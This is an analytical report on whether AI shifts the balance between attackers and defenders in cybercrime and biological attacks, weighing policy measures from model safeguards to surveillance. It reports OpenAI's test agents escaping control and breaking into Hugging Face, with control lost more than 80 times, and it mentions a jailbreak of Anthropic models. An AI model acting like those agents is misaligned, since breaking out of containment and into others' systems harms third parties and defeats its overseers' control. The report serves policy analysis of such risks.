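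The rise in attacks in October makes a short delay the most plausible explanation for common cybercrime. An open letter with more than 100 signatories had warned of such a delay, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. But one month of high counts is weak evidence of a lasting change. If the delay has ended, counts should stay high through the winter and also rise at companies that saw no increase in October. If the PHP flaws caused most of the surge, counts should fall as websites install the patches.

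### What the absence of an attack can show

For the worst attacks, there may be nothing to count. In the past 25 years, no individual or small group has carried out a known biological attack that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. If such attacks happen independently at a constant yearly rate, then

*chance of no attack in T years = e^(−rate × T)*

The highest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that would give only a 5% chance of such a long quiet period. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, that rate is about 3 divided by the number of years:

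*3 / 25 = 0.12 attacks a year*

This is about one attack every eight years. It is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and a rate of one attack every thousand years would fit the record better.

The calculation assumes that the rate stayed the same for all 25 years. If AI changed the conditions a year ago, only the last year is evidence about the new rate, because attackers didn't have the new models in the other 24. That would raise the limit from 0.12 attacks a year to 3.

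Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the rate of attacks is still 0.01 a year and that AI has raised it to 0.1. A year without an attack has a 99% chance under the old rate and a 90% chance under the new one, so seeing such a year should lower the analyst's belief in the tenfold rise only from 50% to 48%. It would take about 33 quiet years in a row for the record to be 20 times as likely under the old rate as under the new one. A year with at least one attack should raise that belief to about 91%. The record of attacks therefore gives poor warning of a rise, because it takes decades to provide reassurance and provides strong evidence of danger only after the harm is done.

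Less serious events happen more often than severe attacks and may give earlier warning. Aviation regulators study near misses as well as crashes, and an analyst could similarly count foiled plots, suspicious orders of biological materials and accounts that developers close because the user was researching weapons. These counts can rise because people look harder. A single well-documented case, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting, can show where prevention failed but not how often it fails. And small events predict large ones only if both have similar causes, which is doubtful when a small attack needs a stolen password and a catastrophic one needs years of laboratory work.

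Where even near misses are scarce, the judgment must rest mainly on direct evidence about each factor in the chain, such as results from uplift trials and tests on simulated networks. These results are imperfect, but they can change within months of a new model's release.

### Whether earlier technologies moved the balance

A longer historical record may help compensate for AI's short one. Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and technological progress, argued in 2023 that the balance between offense and defense has rarely changed much, even during technological revolutions. Anyone who predicts that AI will change it radically therefore has to explain why AI is different.

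Tabarrok's main example is cybersecurity. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, and terrorists now carry more computing power in their pockets than a large company once owned. Yet cybercrime has neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet economy. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok considers roughly in line with economic growth and the economy's shift online.

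The second set of data covers deaths in war, as a share of the population, from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. Tabarrok adds that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. One possible explanation is that most attackers are also defenders. An invading army has to hold what it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes either attack or defense easier may leave the balance of power unchanged.

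Critics point to technologies that clearly helped one side. Castles favored defenders until cannons could break their walls, and barbed wire and machine guns protected the trenches of the First World War. That war also shows why deaths are a poor measure of the balance, since millions died even though defense had a strong advantage. The death rate depends on how often and how long states fight, as well as on how easily an attack succeeds.

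The cyber evidence has a similar weakness. Damage may have stayed bearable because defenders worked harder as attacks improved. Losses can stay stable while the balance shifts toward attack if defenders spend more to offset the shift. Growth of 4% a year for 40 years multiplies a budget almost fivefold, and the military budget leaves out spending by the companies and hospitals that run most of the networks at risk.

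The record of biological attacks is too small to support the argument. Even if cheaper biotechnology had raised the rate of severe attacks fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05 a year, the chance of seeing none in 25 years would still be 29%.

Another reply is that some delays don't shrink when technology improves. Suppose an attacker needs 15 days to exploit a flaw, while a defender needs ten days to prepare a fix and two for a manager to approve it. The defender finishes three days before the attacker. If AI makes all the technical work ten times faster, the attacker needs 1.5 days and the defender needs three, because the manager still takes two. After past advances, such delays may still have been too short to matter, so one couldn't predict from that history when they would start to determine who finishes first.

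A stable average can also hide rising variance. An attack that kills 10,000 people once a century causes the same average number of deaths as one that kills 100 every year. But 50 years of records would have about a 61% chance of containing no attack of the larger kind, which would make the world look much safer than it was.

Greater variance is especially dangerous when losses are unrecoverable. A hospital that loses $2 million to cybercrime every year can plan for it, but one with a 5% chance each year of losing $40 million may have to close permanently the first time it happens, even though its average loss is the same. Deaths in a pandemic are also irreversible, however much defenses improve afterward.

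Tabarrok is right that an impressive new technology isn't enough to show that attackers will win. The historical argument is strongest for ordinary cybercrime, where there are many attacks to learn from and most victims recover. Even if incidents doubled in October 2026, cybercrime could remain a costly nuisance. The argument is much weaker for lone attackers. Most of the data on war concern states, which have territory to defend and rivals who can retaliate, whereas someone who plans to die in an attack has almost nothing to protect.

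## Choosing measures that favor defense

It may take years for recorded attacks to show whether AI has shifted the balance, so governments and companies have to choose measures while still unsure. The chain of factors helps them compare measures, because each one works mainly by changing one or two factors.

| Measure | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Safeguards, verified access and removal of hazardous training data | Share of motivated people able to act |
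| Rules on publishing research | Share able to act, and share of attempts that succeed |
| Help for weakly protected organizations | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Backups, spare equipment and emergency practice | Damage per attack |
| Catching and punishing attackers | Number of people motivated |
| Developer liability and AI safety laws | Share able to act, by making developers more careful |
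| Slowing AI development | Every factor that AI affects, by delaying the change |
| Surveillance | Share stopped beforehand |

Halving any one factor halves the expected damage. The choice of measure therefore depends on how much it changes its factor, how long the change lasts and what the measure costs.

### Limits on capability

Safeguards work best against people who depend on a company's model and give up easily. Much of the burden falls on legitimate users. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to help analyze the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests, according to Aspen Digital, a technology program at the Aspen Institute, an American think tank. Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

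Safeguards fail when someone finds a jailbreak, a way around a model's refusals. In June, the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to a report of a jailbreak, then lifted them on June 30. Anthropic then described how the same jailbreak had performed on less capable commercial models. Aspen Digital saw this as indirectly questioning whether the restrictions had achieved anything.

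Verified access can reduce how much safeguards hinder defenders. The developer checks who a customer is and relaxes the safeguards for approved security teams, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. This works when the people who most need the model can easily prove who they are. A bank can do so in a day, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may have no employer to vouch for them. Verified access fails if an attacker steals an approved account or works for an approved company. Defenders can also lose access suddenly if a government or developer changes the rules, so they need a backup model.

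#### Removing hazardous material from training

A developer that publishes a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning dangerous skills, since it can't rely on refusals or monitoring. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and practice tasks but kept general coding skills.

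Cutting data from training had a modest effect on the model's hacking skills. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The released model therefore kept about five-sixths of the uncut version's improvement over K3. This is probably because exploiting a flaw depends mostly on understanding code, which also makes the model useful to programmers. Removing data should work better where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge, as in some parts of biology.

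The cuts may still have mattered, because an attacker gains only what a new model adds to those already available. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model that attackers could already download, scored 85.7% on this test. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than that with the cuts, but would have scored higher without them. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability. If every company follows that rule, however, they can all release models as capable as the one released by the least careful company.

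Attackers can also train the missing skill back into an open-weight model, though this takes data, computing power and some expertise. Leaving the skill out also makes the model less useful to defenders. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organizations check their own software, including neglected old systems. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also worse at confirming them.

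### When publication helps defenders

Publishing research on a weakness can help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) sets out the conditions that determine who gains more. Publication adds little to attackers' abilities if they would soon have discovered the weakness anyway, or if they lack the skill to use what they learn. It helps defenders most if they would not otherwise have known about the weakness, if it brings more people to work on a solution, and if there is a good solution that can reach everyone who needs it at low cost.

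Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a company can write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming the same of their own field. A method that makes it easier to deceive people, for example, exploits human judgment, which nobody can patch.

A hypothetical flaw in 10,000 computers shows how the conditions interact. If five attackers know about it, there are 50,000 possible pairs of attacker and victim. If publication raises the number of attackers to 50 and owners patch 9,000 of the computers, the remaining 1,000 computers still leave 50,000 pairs. Disclosure that multiplies the number of attackers by ten therefore helps only if owners patch more than 90% of the computers. But if all 50 attackers would have found the flaw anyway, secrecy would have left 500,000 pairs, so publication prevents most of the danger.

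Speed also matters. Attackers went after the PHP flaws within hours of their disclosure in October 2026, long before most organizations could have installed a patch. Telling the software's maker first and leaving out the details an attacker would need both reduce this problem. But withholding details prevents other researchers from checking the work or building on it. It also fails if the details leak or if attackers rediscover them, and AI is making rediscovery more likely.

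### Restricting models or helping defenders

Aspen Digital argues that the US government responded to Claude Mythos Preview by restricting models when it should have focused on helping operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves. An executive order signed on June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers share powerful models with the government up to 30 days before release. The export restrictions followed ten days later, and in July members of Congress proposed two bills that would let the government restrict or shut down dangerous models. Meanwhile, the median time to fully fix a flaw that attackers were known to exploit had risen from 32 days to 43.

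The government also did some defensive work, so the criticism is about emphasis. The same executive order directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help states and infrastructure operators get security tools. CISA has told federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first, based on whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it would do. In July the administration announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the handling of flaws. But Aspen Digital found no public explanation of how the clearinghouse would help organizations that can't afford to fix the flaws it tells them about.

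Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalog of useful AI models and tools, along with worked examples and training for the people who would use them. The training is essential because a small water company with a powerful model but nobody to check its findings gets a long list of possible flaws without its equipment becoming any safer. Such help also fails if the company uses it as a reason to cut its own security budget. It works best when someone else can do most of the work, such as by replacing old equipment or running a shared security service for many small organizations.

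Spending on recovery reduces the damage from each attack, whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or no AI at all. A power company can keep spare parts and practice running its equipment by hand, and a hospital can keep backups that an intruder on its network can't reach. These measures fail when nobody tests them, and managers tend to cut them because they cost money every year and have no visible benefit until something goes wrong.

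There is a good case for restrictions too. A few companies can limit a model within days, while thousands of utilities and hospitals need months or years to improve their defenses. Restrictions are also reversible, since a government can loosen a limit that proves unnecessary but can't take back published weights. The UK AI Security Institute has called the growing cyber abilities of open-weight models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The case is strongest for biological attack, because many defenses against it take longer to build than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail frontier models in cyber tests.

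Restrictions delay attackers, so their value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. If access were restricted for six months and a water company made no repairs, it would end up about as exposed as before. Aspen Digital's criticism is therefore most convincing for old infrastructure, which needs physical work and staff more than a short delay in attacks.

### Liability and other laws

Better cooperation between police forces would deter some criminals, but the threat of punishment has little effect on state hackers or people who plan to die. Lawmakers have therefore also turned to the companies that build the models.

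Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent an expected $50 million in harm to strangers. Society gains $40 million if the developer adopts it, but a developer that pays for none of the harm loses $10 million. If courts made the developer pay for more than a fifth of the harm, the safeguard would be worth its cost to the developer.

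Holding developers liable works when victims can trace the harm to a developer that has enough money to pay. It works badly for the largest disasters, since a company worth $5 billion can't cover $100 billion in damage. It also does little when an attacker uses a copy of an open-weight model that someone modified anonymously. The main drawback is that developers who fear lawsuits may become too cautious and refuse harmless requests from doctors and security researchers.

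#### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

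California is suing OpenAI under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not a law about AI. The state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and putting the public at risk, Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. It wants civil penalties and a court order requiring the company to remove the danger. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer, according to Wells's *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026).

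Public nuisance claims over products have had mixed results. In 2019 paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a nuisance case that ten California cities and counties brought over lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a large nuisance judgment against an opioid maker. California's case may be easier to prove than one about misuse by customers, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. A win would show that a developer must contain its own experiments, but would not settle whether it is responsible when a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital.

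#### Laws on frontier AI

US state bills have focused more on transparency and less on liability since California's governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost its liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them.

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety information and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who reveal dangers (Center Forward, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers can already register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a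 similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

The New York law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's public records law does not cover those reports. Secrecy can keep details from attackers, but it also keeps outside researchers from learning how often incidents happen, so the state should at least publish yearly totals.

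The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act presumes that these rules cover any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can extend them to smaller models, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*. This power is useful because training a model to a given level of ability takes less computation over time. A model below the threshold in 2028 may be able to do everything a covered model can do today.

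The United States has no comparable federal law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes active federal opposition to state rules, but also a growing consensus among lawmakers that developers should publish safety plans. OpenAI has proposed writing the state laws into federal law and then barring states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but if it proved weak, states could not make up for it by passing stricter ones.

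AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable, but transparency prevents attacks only if someone acts on what a company reveals. A developer could publish a poor safety plan, follow it exactly and still release a model that makes attacks easier.

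David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, prefers liability to government approval of models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe will also extend strict product liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, victims must prove that a defect harmed them, but not that the maker was careless. The rules exempt open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so they won't cover every open-weight model.

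### Slowing development

Slower AI progress delays new help for both attackers and defenders, but it gives defenders time to repair flaws that existing models have already found. The delay favors defenders more when repairs are limited by how much work people can do, as with open-source maintainers who already have far more reports than they can handle. It does not stop attackers from using models they have already downloaded.

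*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block the training or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. A "speed limit" would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before they use a much stronger model to build the next one. The fifth principle is to moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

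Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the proposed answer to competition from China combines limits at home with export controls on chips and stronger protection against theft and distillation. Anthropic has already delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei says voluntary steps are not enough because one company that ignores them can put the public at risk.

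Critics object that such rules would entrench the companies already ahead. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. After an earlier essay by Amodei in September, Sacks told AI companies to slow down by themselves if they wanted to and to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unrestrained competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

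The objection that rules favor large companies is strong where the rules impose a fixed cost. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. A revenue threshold like New York's removes most of this problem. A speed limit can help smaller companies, because it holds back the leaders while others catch up. The greater danger is that the leading companies would help decide what counts as safe. An independent regulator could reduce that danger if it had its own experts and published its reasons.

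Slowing down would fail if an important developer stayed outside the rules or if defenders wasted the extra time. Congress may take up legislation after Democrats take control in January, but one expert told Stanton that the administration would veto it.

### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

Stronger surveillance would stop a larger share of attackers before they act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Bostrom's main example is an imagined world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that nuclear weapons would be so hard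 to make.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, the world has limited ability to prevent crimes or solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would destroy civilization if they could. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

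Ordinary policing would be far too weak in such a world. Suppose 1,000 people a year are willing and able to cause devastation. Jensen and colleagues found that 64% of American mass-casualty plots were foiled. If the police stopped the same share of these people, 360 would get through. To keep the chance of even one success down to 1% a year, the police would have to stop about 99.999% of them. Even a 1% yearly risk adds up to a 63% chance of disaster over a century.

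Bostrom considers several responses, including restricting dangerous technologies, changing people's motives and strengthening global government. One illustration is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behavior, and officers check what it flags. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true and acknowledges that such a system could itself cause a catastrophe by enabling tyranny.

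Governments have often abused surveillance powers much weaker than constant recording of everyone. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms in the 1960s, and in 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency listed 12 cases of people deliberately misusing its surveillance systems, some to spy on lovers. These abuses happened even though both agencies had rules and supervisors. Recording everyone all the time would give far more people the opportunity for such abuse.

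Errors would be a problem even if officials were honest. A system that monitored eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in a million each day would produce 8,000 false alarms a day, or nearly three million a year. To catch almost every attacker, officers would have to act on weak evidence, which would mean raiding homes and detaining people who had done nothing.

The most serious objection is that universal surveillance would concentrate power. Those who controlled the system could use it against opponents as easily as against terrorists, and could keep doing so indefinitely. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 full-time employees to watch 16 million people. A staff that large is expensive and may include people who refuse orders, but AI would remove much of that limit. If universal surveillance carried a 1% chance each year of coming under a tyrant's control, the chance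 over a century would also be 63%. Whether surveillance would still be worthwhile depends on how likely the black ball is, and nobody has a good estimate.

No technology known today makes devastation as easy as Bostrom's imagined bomb, so the present case for watching everyone is weak. Monitoring specific activities, such as orders for sensitive biological materials or the use of powerful hacking models, is easier to justify because it intrudes on far fewer people. It works when attackers have to go through a few suppliers, but not when they can use an open-weight model at home. Court warrants, independent inspections and laws that expire unless renewed can limit abuse of monitoring, and the same protections should apply to any duty to report users' threats.

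### A choice between two measures

Suppose a country worries about attackers breaking into its power companies and causing severe blackouts. Each year, 100 people or groups want to do this, and a new AI model has raised the share who are able to try to 20%. The authorities stop 10% of those before they attack, 1% of the remaining attempts succeed, and each successful attack does $2 billion in damage.

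*100 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.18 successful attacks a year*

*0.18 × $2 billion = $360 million in expected damage a year*

The government is considering two measures for the next two years. Strict access limits on the new model would cost $20 million and halve the share able to act, but only for six months, until a comparable open-weight model appears, so the share would average 15% in the first year and return to 20% in the second. Help for small power companies would cost $150 million. It would pay for better security and faster recovery, but most of the work would not be finished until the second year.

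| Measure and year | Share able | Share of attempts that succeed | Damage per attack | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, each year | 20% | 1% | $2 billion | $360 million |
| Access limits, year 1 | 15% | 1% | $2 billion | $270 million |
| Access limits, year 2 | 20% | 1% | $2 billion | $360 million |
| Help, year 1 | 20% | 0.9% | $1.8 billion | $292 million |
| Help, year 2 | 20% | 0.6% | $1.2 billion | $130 million |

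Access limits do better in the first year, but help does better over the two years combined. The limits prevent $90 million in expected damage, or $70 million after subtracting their cost. Help prevents about $299 million, or $149 million after its cost, and much of the benefit would continue into the third year.

The result depends mainly on two of the assumptions. The limits would be the better choice if they held for more than about 11 months instead of six. They would also be better if the help program achieved less than about 74% of the expected savings, which could easily happen if the companies can't hire the staff to use it. The analyst should therefore look hardest for evidence on how soon open-weight models will catch up and how quickly small power companies can make repairs.

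Access limits could also hinder defenders by keeping the power companies' own security teams from using the model. If that raised the share of attempts that succeed from 1% to 1.2% in the first year, expected damage that year would rise from $270 million to $324 million. Verified access for those teams would prevent most of that increase.

If the government can afford both measures, it should adopt both. Together they would prevent about $372 million in damage and cost $170 million. Adding the limits to the help program would prevent another $73 million in damage for an extra $20 million, because the limits reduce the danger in the months before the repairs are finished.
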